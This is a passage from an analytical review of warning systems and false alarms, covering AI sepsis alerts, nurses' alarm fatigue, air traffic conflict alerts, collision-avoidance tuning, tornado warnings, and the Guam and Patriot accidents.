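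The harm from muting a second alert depends on how staff treat the first. If they watch the patient more closely afterwards, muting does little harm. If they examine the patient, find nothing and move on, muting removes the warning they need. A hospital could reduce that risk by letting a sharp rise in the score override the mute.

### Do sepsis alerts save lives?

An accurate alert is of no benefit to a patient unless it changes treatment. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, looked for studies in which staff used an AI system on real patients and researchers compared the results with some alternative. They found four on sepsis:

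| System | Comparison | Patients with sepsis | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS, five US hospitals | Staff confirmed the alert within 3 hours, or did not | 6,877 | Deaths 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation |
| COMPOSER, two US emergency departments | After introduction, against a forecast from earlier data | 6,217 | Deaths 1.9 points lower |
| Alert plus a message to a pharmacist, one US emergency department | Patients assigned at random | 598 | Median time to antibiotics 2.3 hours instead of 3.0 |
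| Machine-learning alert, one Thai emergency department | Shifts assigned at random to this alert or a rule-based one | 574 | 68.4% got antibiotics within an hour instead of 60.1% |

The study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) reports the largest reduction in deaths but has the weakest comparison. TREWS asks a doctor or nurse to confirm or reject each alert, and the study compares patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly with patients whose alerts were not. The system monitored both groups, so the study does not show what happens when a hospital turns it on. Staff may confirm an alert faster when the case is clear-cut or the ward is well staffed, and either could improve survival even if the alert had no effect. The researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, but Taj and colleagues still rated the study at serious risk of bias from confounding.

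The size of the effect is another reason for caution. The 3.3-point difference amounts to a 19% reduction in deaths. If mortality rises by 4% with each hour of delay, as cited earlier, treatment would have to start about five hours sooner to achieve that. Prompt attention could help in other ways, such as through fluids and closer monitoring, but a difference this large could also mean that the two groups of patients differed from the start.

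COMPOSER's result has a different weakness, which is that other things in the two departments may have changed at the same time. But antibiotics came sooner only when the nurse who received the alert said she would notify the doctor immediately, which is some evidence that the effect was real.

Studies that compare death rates before and after an alert can also mislead if the alert changes who gets the diagnosis. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 patients with sepsis and 20 die. It then introduces an alert that identifies 25 more patients with mild sepsis who would have recovered anyway. The death rate falls from 20% to 16%, although 20 patients still die. The Mass General Brigham researchers raise this problem about a study by Cull and colleagues, in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced an alert based on Epic's model.

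The two randomised trials avoid most of these problems, but they mainly measured speed of treatment. In the Thai trial, more patients with the AI alert also got antibiotics within three hours (94.5%, compared with 89.0% in the comparison group). Their median time to antibiotics was only four minutes shorter, at 46 minutes rather than 50, so much effect on deaths was unlikely. The comparison group had a simpler alert, so the trial shows the advantage of a better alert over a simpler one. In the American trial, patients with the alert spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the others. This is the best randomised evidence here that an AI sepsis alert helps patients, though it comes from one department and the message to the pharmacist may account for much of the benefit.

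#### The largest trial

Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, ran a far larger trial in five Saudi hospitals. The alert system used a fixed rule instead of AI and flagged patients with at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and a changed mental state. Alerts were hidden from staff on every ward at first, and the wards then switched to visible alerts in random order. The trial counted deaths among all 60,055 patients, so extra diagnoses of mild sepsis could not distort the result.

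In the trial, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days with visible alerts and 3.1% with silent ones, according to a Critical Care Reviews summary. Yet after statistical adjustment, visible alerts reduced the risk of death by 15%, with a 95% interval of 7% to 23%. The adjustment matters so much because every ward had its silent period first, so the visible alerts came later in the COVID-19 pandemic, when 11.8% of patients arrived with COVID-19, compared with 5.2% in the silent periods. Correcting for this makes sense, but the benefit then depends on whether the statistical model's correction is accurate. In Sensible Medicine's *sepsis screening decreases mortality*, a physician complained that the paper never discussed whether such a small absolute difference mattered clinically.

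The trial also measured possible harms, which most studies of alerts leave out. With visible alerts, and after the same kind of adjustment, the odds of an emergency resuscitation call were 24% higher, those of starting dialysis or similar kidney treatment 20% higher, and those of a new infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on, 30% higher. Among patients who triggered an alert, 81% started antibiotics when staff could see it and 72% when they could not. However, new infections or colonisation with drug-resistant bacteria were less common with visible alerts. The increases in harm depend on the adjustment as much as the benefit does. If these increases are real, false alarms about sepsis can harm patients as well as take up nurses' time, which lowers the cost ratio.

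#### Pooling the studies

Two meta-analyses seem to disagree about whether sepsis alerts reduce deaths. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with alerts (interval 9% to 29%). Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck (2025), in *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality*, included only randomised trials and concluded that the evidence was insufficient to recommend screening for sepsis. Across seven trials with 3,409 patients, the odds of death were 16% lower with alerts, but the interval ran from 40% lower to 18% higher. Patients received antibiotics only five minutes sooner on average.

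The two estimates are close but differ in certainty. The randomised trials were too small to settle the question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 14% to 12%, a trial would need about 4,400 patients with sepsis in each group, more than twice as many as all seven trials had together. Their combined result is compatible with either a worthwhile benefit or none. The search that found these trials ended before the Saudi results appeared. The Saudi trial makes some benefit more likely, but it tested a simple rule on wards with a structured response to each alert.

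### What staff do when an alert appears

How often staff respond to sepsis alerts varies widely between the systems with published records. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals. Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of them, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, cites one major health system where staff acknowledged 13% of Epic sepsis alerts in 2023.

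The difference in accuracy may explain some of this gap. Staff confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, whereas the Michigan test of Epic's first model found a PPV of 12%. This fits the earlier experiments, in which people responded less readily to alarms with a lower PPV. But the two systems also differed in how they presented alerts and how much the hospitals supported them. The commentary credits the early involvement of nurses and doctors in the design of TREWS. After staff gave feedback, for example, the designers made the system wait for a sign of organ damage before alerting, which makes alerts more convincing but delays them.

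Staff confirmation is also an imperfect measure of whether an alert was right. Doctors may confirm a doubtful case because they trust the system, or reject a true one because they are busy. *Transforming sepsis management* reports a PPV of about 27% for TREWS, well below the 38% that staff confirmed.

Acknowledgement rates can overstate how often an alert changes a patient's care. In the Saudi trial, on wards with visible alerts, nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of the patients who triggered them, and doctors for 72%. Within 12 hours, 14% of these patients had a blood test for lactate, a standard early check for sepsis, compared with 10% on wards with silent alerts. For intravenous fluids, the figures were 14% and 7%. Staff may have examined the other patients and rightly decided that they needed nothing more. But a hospital that treated acknowledgement as compliance would have concluded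 that the alert changed care for nearly three in four patients. The differences between wards amount to about one more patient in 25 tested for lactate and one more in 13 given fluids.

Routing alerts to someone outside the ward can protect ward staff from weak ones. Taj and colleagues describe Advance Alert Monitor, a system that watches for any kind of serious deterioration on the wards of 19 US hospitals. It sends its alerts to nurses in a remote centre, who review the records and call the hospital's rapid response team only when they are concerned. This is a working example of the two-stage design discussed earlier, with the remote nurses as the second stage. About 8% of hospital stays reached the alert threshold. Among those patients, the risk of dying within 30 days was 16% lower at hospitals using the system than at hospitals still waiting for it. The hospitals did not adopt it in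 random order, so other differences may have contributed.

The number of alerts each person gets also matters, and sepsis models can produce few of them. COMPOSER caught 80% of sepsis cases with a PPV of about 20%, yet each nurse received only 1.65 alerts a month, or about one true alert every three months. The system's own false alarms are unlikely to tire her, but she will also learn very little about its accuracy from experience.

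### What nurses say about alarms

Most alarms nurses hear come from bedside monitors, ventilators and pumps. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies of these alarms and cites a range of 150 to 400 a day, most of them false. A sepsis alert adds little to that total, but the nurses who receive it may already have learned to ignore alarms. Reducing the number of monitor alarms might therefore improve nurses' response to sepsis alerts more than raising the sepsis threshold would.

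In one of the reviewed surveys, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. In another, 87% said alarms interfered with their ability to work and 81% said they added to their workload. These figures seem to conflict with the records, in which staff evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts.

Both can be true, because the survey figure is a share of nurses, while the records give a share of alerts. A nurse who ignores one alarm in fifty could agree that alarm fatigue leads people to ignore alarms, and so could a nurse who has only seen colleagues do it. The nurses were also describing monitors that sound hundreds of times a day, whereas TREWS averaged about 43 alerts a day across five hospitals. The surveys are good evidence that the problem is widespread and that nurses find it exhausting, but they don't give the compliance rate that a hospital needs to choose a threshold.

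Researchers do not agree on what alarm fatigue is. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that many described the term only loosely or did not define it. Of the 27 ways of measuring it that the review counted, 16 relied on questionnaires, six relied on direct observation, such as timing responses or counting alarms, four were laboratory measures, and one was a set of interviews.

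They propose a working definition in which repeated exposure to frequent alarms, or to alarms that need no action, leads to sensory overload, emotional strain and a gradual loss of responsiveness. This matches what many nurses report, but it combines a cause, a feeling and a behaviour that need not occur together. A nurse may feel worn out by alarms and still answer each one promptly. Another may feel fine and ignore most of them because she has learned, correctly, that they are nearly always false. A questionnaire about strain would identify the nurse who answers alarms and miss the one who ignores them.

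Michels and colleagues found one study in which staff with more than ten years' experience had more alarm fatigue, and others in which experienced staff had less. Findings on sex and education also conflict. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between hospitals, but studies that measure different things under the same name would disagree even without them.

The definition also doesn't specify whether fatigue comes from false alarms or from alarms in general. Michels and colleagues note that too many true alarms can cause it as well. As with the judges in the model described earlier, better accuracy alone would help only if false alarms are the cause. If the total number of alarms is the cause, a hospital would have to raise the threshold or send some alerts elsewhere. To find out the cause on its own wards, it would need to record how quickly staff respond, how many alarms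 they have recently heard and how many of those were false.

### Changing the threshold on a live system

NewYork-Presbyterian, a large hospital system, tested a stricter alert on its maternity wards. The usual adult criteria for a possible infection include a heart rate above 90, which is common in a healthy woman giving birth. *Impact of revised criteria set on electronic early‐warning infection alerts* (Michaels, Stanaj and colleagues, 2024) describes how the hospitals used simulations to choose modified criteria with a heart-rate threshold of 120. They then compared the rate of alerts over eight months in 2022 with the rate over eight months after the change. Clinicians also read the charts of patients with a recorded diagnosis of sepsis to find cases with no earlier alert.

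The chart review makes this a proper test of a stricter threshold because it checks for misses as well as counting alerts. Bråberg and colleagues cite a study in which training nurses to set alarm limits for each patient reduced both false alarms and alarm fatigue. That is encouraging, but neither result shows whether the new limits led to more misses.

In the maternity test, the clinicians reviewed charts only from the period after the change, so they could count the cases the new criteria missed but not how many of those the old criteria would have caught. A hospital can find this out by leaving the old alert running silently. Wong and colleagues did so when their hospitals replaced Epic's first model with the second, which let them compare both versions on the same patients. With both versions running, staff need to read only the charts of patients whom only one version flagged, plus a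 sample of the rest to look for cases that both missed.

Even a careful review may find too few cases to show whether a new threshold is safe. If sepsis developed in 1 of every 1,000 births, a hospital that followed 10,000 births after raising its threshold would expect about 10 cases. If the alert caught all 10, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. The hospital would know within weeks how many fewer alerts its staff received, but it would have to collect cases for years or pool its records with other hospitals to learn whether the new threshold was safe.

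## Records from aviation and public weather warnings

Air traffic controllers and pilots were receiving collision warnings, and the American public tornado warnings, long before hospitals had sepsis models. Air traffic computers project flight paths using fixed rules, and human forecasters decide when to issue a tornado warning, so most of these warnings do not come from machine learning. They are still relevant to AI advice because a missed danger can kill, the same people receive warnings for years, and researchers have compared the warnings with what happened next. These records only partly support the cry-wolf effect.

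### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

A conflict alert appears on a controller's radar display when the computer projects that two aircraft will soon be closer than the rules allow. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined the radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five facilities. They worked out whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, and how long that took. They found that 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts did not respond to fewer of the true ones or respond later, as they should have if false alerts had taught them to ignore the system. Aircraft did not break the separation rules more often at those facilities either.

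With only five facilities, this comparison could easily have missed a real effect. If each facility counts as one data point, a correlation has to be about 0.88 or stronger to be statistically significant. The alerts were also fairly good by the standards of this field, with a PPV of 53%. In the chemical-plant experiments described earlier, people who could check an alarm mostly kept responding even at a PPV of 10%, and a controller can check an alert by looking at the same screen.

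Some conflict alert systems have a much higher share of false alarms. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 alerts from a system covering upper airspace in West Africa and judged 313 of them false. Only two alerts in 11 months were true, a PPV of 0.6%. The result from the five facilities can't be used to predict how controllers respond to a system like that.

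#### What controllers did

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran its own study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) matched conflict alerts and low-altitude warnings to recordings of what controllers said over the radio.

| | Conflict alerts, en route | Conflict alerts, near airports | Low-altitude warnings, en route | Low-altitude warnings, near airports |
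|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts studied | 231 | 376 | 46 | 132 |
| Alerts that got a response | 38% | 56% | 9% | 39% |
| Upper estimate of unnecessary alerts | 87% | 81% | 97% | 87% |

The last row adds the alerts that got no response to those where the controller had already acted. For conflict alerts en route, 62% got no response, and controllers had already acted in about two-thirds of the other 38%. The shares in the last row are much higher than the 47% that Wickens and colleagues found because they include alerts that were true but unnecessary, such as those about a real conflict the controller was already dealing with. Many alerts also concerned military, training or helicopter flights whose paths the controllers had agreed in advance.

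Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often responded before the alert, which could explain why false alerts seemed to do little harm. Allendoerfer and colleagues were more worried, calling unnecessary alerts the alerting systems' most serious problem for users and warning that so many could desensitise controllers, although their data could not show whether this had happened. In their recordings, controllers responded to 394 aircraft involved in conflict alerts, and in 67% of these cases they did so before the alert. Some of those responses could be coincidences, such as a routine turn that happened to resolve the conflict. Coincidence is a much less likely explanation for traffic advisories, which tell a pilot where the other aircraft is, and 245 of the 357 advisories (69%) came before the alert. When a controller's first action came after the alert, the median delay was 78 seconds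 for an advisory and about 88 seconds for most instructions to change course, speed or height. These long delays suggest that controllers were watching how the situation developed.

So the explanation holds up, but it makes the lack of a cry-wolf effect less reassuring. If controllers act mainly on what they see themselves, their response rate is weak evidence of how much they trust the alerts. An alert matters most when a controller has overlooked a conflict, and such cases may be almost absent from these data. In the FAA's larger sample of 1,573 conflict alerts, none led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller letting aircraft get too close. Controllers who kept watching the traffic could have achieved the same result while ignoring every alert. The true error rate could also be as high as 1 in 500 alerts, the upper limit at 95% confidence.

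Also, when a controller turned an aircraft, nobody knows whether it would otherwise have come too close to the other one. Allendoerfer and colleagues treated an alert as a nuisance if the controller did not respond and no error followed, which would include harmless alerts that the controller failed to notice.

#### When the alert was needed

In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The federal accident investigator, the NTSB (2026), found that one controller was handling helicopters as well as other local traffic. According to AeroXplorer's *100% Preventable*, a conflict warning appeared when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart, but the controller, who had 12 aircraft to handle in two minutes, did not issue a safety alert. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* reports that the helicopter crew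 believed they had the other traffic in sight.

A conflict alert is usually redundant when a crew has the other aircraft in sight and is keeping clear of it, but the controller's screen can look much the same when the crew is mistaken. This kind of case could not be tested with the FAA's 1,573 alerts. However, one accident is not enough to show that earlier nuisance alerts caused the controller's silence. AVweb's summary lists the design of the airspace, too much reliance on pilots seeing each other, and the controller's workload among the parts of the probable cause.

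The NTSB recommended more noticeable conflict alerts that reflect how severe the conflict is. Allendoerfer and colleagues had recommended graded alerts in 2007, 19 years earlier. But the evidence for grading is mixed. Wickens and Colcombe found that a three-level traffic alert gave student pilots no overall benefit over a two-level one.

The FAA study also proposed a snooze button that would let a controller silence an alert, which would return if the conflict lasted, say, another 20 seconds or became more urgent. Controllers are wary of suppressing alerts because they expect blame if an accident follows, and the Guam crash, described in the next section, shows why regulators are wary too. A snooze would reduce the risk of such an accident because it would silence only the mild form of the warning.

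### Tuning a collision-avoidance system

Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), the last defence if controllers and crews fail to keep two airliners apart. It tells the pilots to climb, descend or level off, following a large set of hand-written rules. A small revision of those rules took nearly six years. For its successor, ACAS X, the designers instead assign a penalty to each bad outcome, and a computer calculates the advice that minimises the expected total penalty.

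FAA slides give an example penalty of 1 for a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The other example penalties are 0.01 for an alert, another 0.01 for reversing its direction, and 0.009 for strengthening it. Under the threshold rule derived earlier, an alert would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a near mid-air collision by more than 1 percentage point.

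But ACAS X can also wait, because it reconsiders its advice every second. Suppose two aircraft have a 10% chance of a near-collision if nobody acts, and an alert now would cut that to 0.1%. The expected cost of alerting now is 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011. If the system waits a few seconds, there is an 85% chance that the other aircraft levels off as planned and no alert is needed. Otherwise the system alerts late, which leaves a 2% risk. Waiting then costs 0.15 × (0.01 + 0.02) = 0.0045, so it is the better choice, although the simple rule would have called for an immediate alert. If a late alert left a 10% risk, waiting would cost 0.0165 and the system should alert at once. (The probabilities are invented.)

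The computer makes this comparison in advance for a vast number of combinations of position and speed and stores the best action for each in a table. The aircraft looks up its situation in the table once a second.

#### Nine rounds of changes

The first set of penalties produced poor advice. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, describe 15 months of tuning. In each round, they measured safety on millions of simulated encounters, generated from a model based on nine months of US radar data. They measured the burden on pilots by replaying more than 100,000 real encounters involving TCAS. Then they compared the results with TCAS's, changed the penalties and generated a new table.

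| Compared with TCAS | First round | Ninth round |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts | Fewer | 50% or 59% fewer |
| Orders to climb or descend | More | 28% fewer |
| Reversals of direction | Nearly 5 times as many | 65% or 68% fewer |
| Alerts to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 54% more | 53% fewer |

(The paper gives two different figures for the final change in alerts and in reversals.)

In one early simulation, the system reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the encounter. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. To reduce needless climbs and descents, they raised the penalty for issuing any alert and added another that grew with the size of the change the pilot would have to make.

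The team adjusted the costs until the system behaved acceptably, so the infinite cost of a second reversal does not mean that it is worse than a collision. The team's value judgements were in what it counted as acceptable, such as the requirement to match or beat TCAS on every measure. The final version fell slightly short of that requirement because it strengthened its alerts 6% more often than TCAS did.

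In the simulations, for every 100 near-collisions that would happen with no system, 3.6 happened with TCAS and 1.5 with ACAS X. These include near-collisions that the advice caused, which fell from 1.6 with TCAS to 0.8 with ACAS X. Here a false alarm can kill as directly as a miss, so counting near-collisions measures the harm from both errors in the same unit.

#### A later test in Europe

EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) tested a later version against TCAS on simulated European traffic and found a smaller gain. When all pilots followed the advice, the safety benefit was 16% to 24% greater than with TCAS. Resolution advisories, the alerts that tell pilots how to manoeuvre, fell by about 60%.

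The new system issued resolution advisories in 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. In all the encounters where it issued none, the aircraft converged very slowly, and the simulations showed no loss of safety from the lack of an advisory. A comparison of hit rates alone would not show this. However, TCAS remained slightly more effective in one altitude band when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system.

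When one pilot ignored the advice, ACAS X's gain over TCAS rose to about 47%. The benefit of ACAS X therefore depends on how often real pilots comply, which neither set of simulations measured. EUROCONTROL used a standard model of a pilot who follows the advice and another of a pilot who does not respond. Neither model accounts for pilots becoming more willing to comply when needless alerts are rarer, so if real pilots do, the simulations understate the benefit.

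Designers also have to decide where to switch the advice off. AVweb reports that the jet's TCAS at Washington worked as designed but gave no resolution advisory because the aircraft was too low. An order to descend near the ground could cause a crash. The NTSB wants the cut-off altitudes lowered, and in 2026 it objected to legislation that would require only a study of whether that was feasible. Designers can't set the cut-off using the relative harm of false alarms and misses in ordinary flight, because wrong advice does more harm closer to the ground.

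### Tornado warnings and deaths

The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. Its main measure of false alarms is the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that are false, which equals 1 minus the PPV. It cannot easily calculate a false-alarm rate in the sense used here, because there is no natural way to count the times forecasters rightly issued no warning.

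Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested whether false alarms lead to more deaths and injuries. They used a regression to compare casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across parts of the country with different false-alarm ratios, adjusting for other influences, including how strong each tornado was and how much advance warning people had. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. The result held when they calculated the ratio over different areas and periods.

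They also found that false alarms and warning time affected casualties by about the same amount. They concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms in return for detecting more tornadoes, or the reverse. We would expect this near the threshold that minimises deaths, where a small move in either direction makes little difference. False alarms also take up people's time and worry them. If those harms count as well, the best threshold is a little stricter than the one that minimises deaths alone.

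This is unusually direct evidence on the outcome that matters, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone sheltered. Places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. The south-eastern states, for example, have many mobile homes, which offer little protection. They also have many brief, weak tornadoes, which make false alarms a particular concern. A regression can adjust for such differences only to the extent that the data measure them.

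#### Asking people whether they sheltered

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 households between 2008 and 2010, usually within a few weeks of a tornado or warning in their county, and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have acted. Their estimates imply that a 10-percentage-point increase in the ratio reduced the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39%.

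People did not seem to know how many warnings were false. When asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings were false in most areas. People who thought false alarms were common were no less likely to act. Past false alarms might change behaviour without people noticing, but the finding could also come from another difference between the counties.

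The design makes that quite possible. The 804 households faced only 17 weather events, so the study has at most 17 county ratios to compare, each tied to a particular storm. Two of the events were false alarms. Each county's ratio was averaged over three years, including the year of the event, so a false alarm raised the ratio in the same county where people saw the least reason to shelter. The response rate was only 11%, partly because the interviewers called each number no more than four times, and Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the result.

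Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the South-east. On average, 87% to 88% of the warnings in participants' counties had been false, but participants estimated under 40%. Neither the actual share of false alarms nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted on a past warning. Those who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, with the odds rising by about 8% for each extra 10 percentage points in their estimate.

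That result may arise because people who pay close attention to the weather notice more false alarms and also take more precautions, rather than because false alarms encourage people to shelter. People who believed the warnings were accurate also reported acting more often, even though this belief should have the opposite effect from believing that false alarms are frequent. After a false alarm, people said they would feel relief and gratitude rather than anger, and 58% said they would be more likely to follow future warnings, but 38% said they would second-guess them. These answers are only people's predictions of how they would react.

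A lack of participants does not explain the disagreement. Lim and colleagues' figures imply that raising the actual ratio by 10 points changed the odds of acting by between a 6% fall and a 15% rise across the two pairs of surveys. That range excludes the 18% fall that Trainor and colleagues found. However, the county ratios were unreliable, and this kind of error makes a real effect look smaller. The average county had about 13 warnings in five years, so if its true ratio were 87%, there would be roughly a one-in-six chance that all 13 were false. Nearly a third of participants lived in counties with a recorded ratio of 100%.

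#### Why the public may not notice false alarms

Thirteen warnings in five years also give people very little experience to learn from. Nobody officially tells the public when a warning has turned out false. If a tornado touches down several miles away, the warning officially counts as a hit, but a family who sheltered and saw nothing may struggle to tell it from a false alarm. The official ratio may therefore be a poor measure of what people experience.

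People may also forgive false alarms that had a visible reason. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, while 35% described a warning without good cause. Similarly, drivers in the experiment described earlier kept trusting a collision warning if they could see what had set it off. People may also keep trusting tornado warnings after a false alarm if they saw a dark sky and felt high winds.

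Unlike households, controllers watch the traffic all day, must assess every conflict alert without delay, and usually see within minutes how the situation ends. False alarms may not change how controllers respond because they have better information than the alert provides, while households perhaps keep responding to warnings because they have little information of their own. A hospital should not assume that either finding applies to its nurses, who get frequent alarms but may not find out for hours whether a sepsis alert was correct.

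#### Fewer false alarms, more missed tornadoes

In the mid-2010s, about 75% of US tornado warnings were false, and forecasters issued warnings for about 7 in 10 confirmed tornadoes. That means about 70 hits, 30 misses and 210 false alarms for every 100 tornadoes. Lim and colleagues cite research showing that the false-alarm ratio, the detection rate and the warning time had all fallen since 2012, as the Weather Service put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms. A stricter threshold produces the same three changes.

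The change followed the disastrous 2011 season. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that almost 80% of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false that year, and quotes a forecaster there who had no doubt that this had killed people. Comparing deaths before and after 2012 would not settle whether he was right. Tornadoes killed 252 people in Alabama on a single day in April 2011, so the result would depend heavily on whether a similar day had occurred since.

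Whether the stricter threshold saves lives depends on which survey is closer to the truth. Suppose it reduces the detection rate from 70% to 60% and the false-alarm ratio from 75% to 65%. If half of the people warned took shelter before the change, 35% of people in a tornado's path were warned and sheltered. That share falls to 30% if false alarms make no difference, as Lim and colleagues found. It would be 33% using Trainor and colleagues' estimate of how false alarms affect any protective action, and 37% using their larger estimate for sheltering.

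## Case reports: air defence, targeting, gun detection and threat referral

Surveys and alert records show how people respond to warnings on average, but seldom how a particular warning failed. Accident investigators and reporters can sometimes trace one failure from the rule someone wrote into the system to the person who acted or didn't.

### Guam: suppressing a warning to stop nuisance alerts

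On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill about 3 miles from Guam's airport at night, killing 228 of the 254 people aboard. The approach controllers had a minimum safe altitude warning, which flashes and sounds when an aircraft is too low or soon will be. It did not go off because the FAA had restricted it.

The NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain* (2000) describes how this happened. In 1990 the FAA installed the warning to cover a radius of 55 nautical miles around the radar. Controllers thought many of the alerts were false, so FAA technicians prepared new software that suppressed every alert within 54 miles. From February 1995 the warning worked only in an outer ring one mile wide, about 4% of the original area. The FAA described this as a temporary fix but could not give investigators the specific reasons for it. Its inspectors noted the restriction in July 1995 but did not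 ask anyone to correct it, and they did not mention it in their 1997 report.

A stricter threshold would have removed alerts about aircraft slightly below the safe altitude and kept those about aircraft far below it. The FAA's software instead cut the hit rate to zero across almost the whole area, including the approach to the runway.

In a simulation with the original settings, the warning went off 64 seconds before the crash. The approach controller would then have had to tell the tower controller, who would have had to tell the crew. The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds was enough for this, but it is less certain that everyone would have responded. The approach controller had stopped monitoring the flight, although the rules required him to continue. A cruder, silent warning did appear on another of his displays 6 seconds before impact, and he took no action.

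The crew also had warnings in the cockpit. An automated voice called out the aircraft's height several times, and the first officer dismissed an alert about the rate of descent. If the captain had begun to climb at the "minimums" call, 12 seconds before impact, the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000) therefore gives the crew's errors as the probable cause and lists the suppressed warning as a contributing factor.

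The FAA adjusted the software to reduce false alerts and restored the warning 17 days after the crash. Controllers then had about 18 nuisance alarms a day. The FAA also decided to control software changes centrally, after its review of other sites found two where the warning altitudes were hundreds of feet too low. The review found no document that set standards for choosing those altitudes.

### Patriot: a broad rule and one minute to decide

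Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks flying objects by radar and classifies them with software. An operator must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the software's criteria for recognising these missiles included their flight profile and their failure to answer an electronic identification signal. The criteria were very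 broad because they covered many types of missile from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The crew had about a minute to decide. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The Tornado's identification equipment also had a fault that its aircrew did not know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew lacked a full picture of the surrounding airspace. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*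 (2004) reports that US Central Command found the battery crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules.

The second incident happened despite a new safeguard. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the system on and off for more than 35 years, describes it in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the Tornado was lost, batteries kept their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before anyone fired. Then radar interference produced a track that the software classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so taking the launchers off standby caused the first available one to fire at once. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's own seeker picked up a US Navy F-18 instead. Its pilot died.

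The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request permission, so the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, which he calls lucky. In less than a month, the rules had gone from allowing units to fire on broad criteria to hardly allowing them to fire at all.

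#### Two ways to count the errors

US Patriot units engaged 11 targets in that campaign, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so the positive predictive value (PPV) was 82%. That would be very good for a sepsis alert, but the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called the 18% error rate unacceptable, because a false alarm here can kill a friendly aircrew.

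Patriot's false-alarm rate was low. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted some 41,000 coalition flights, of which Patriot shot down about one in 20,000. Two of its 11 engagements were still errors because the base rate of enemy missiles was so low. The board found that the designers had built a largely automatic system for heavy missile attacks, whereas in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. By the formula for β*, if the harms were the same, the evidence required before firing should have been over 4,000 times as strong as in an attack with equal numbers of friendly flights and enemy missiles.

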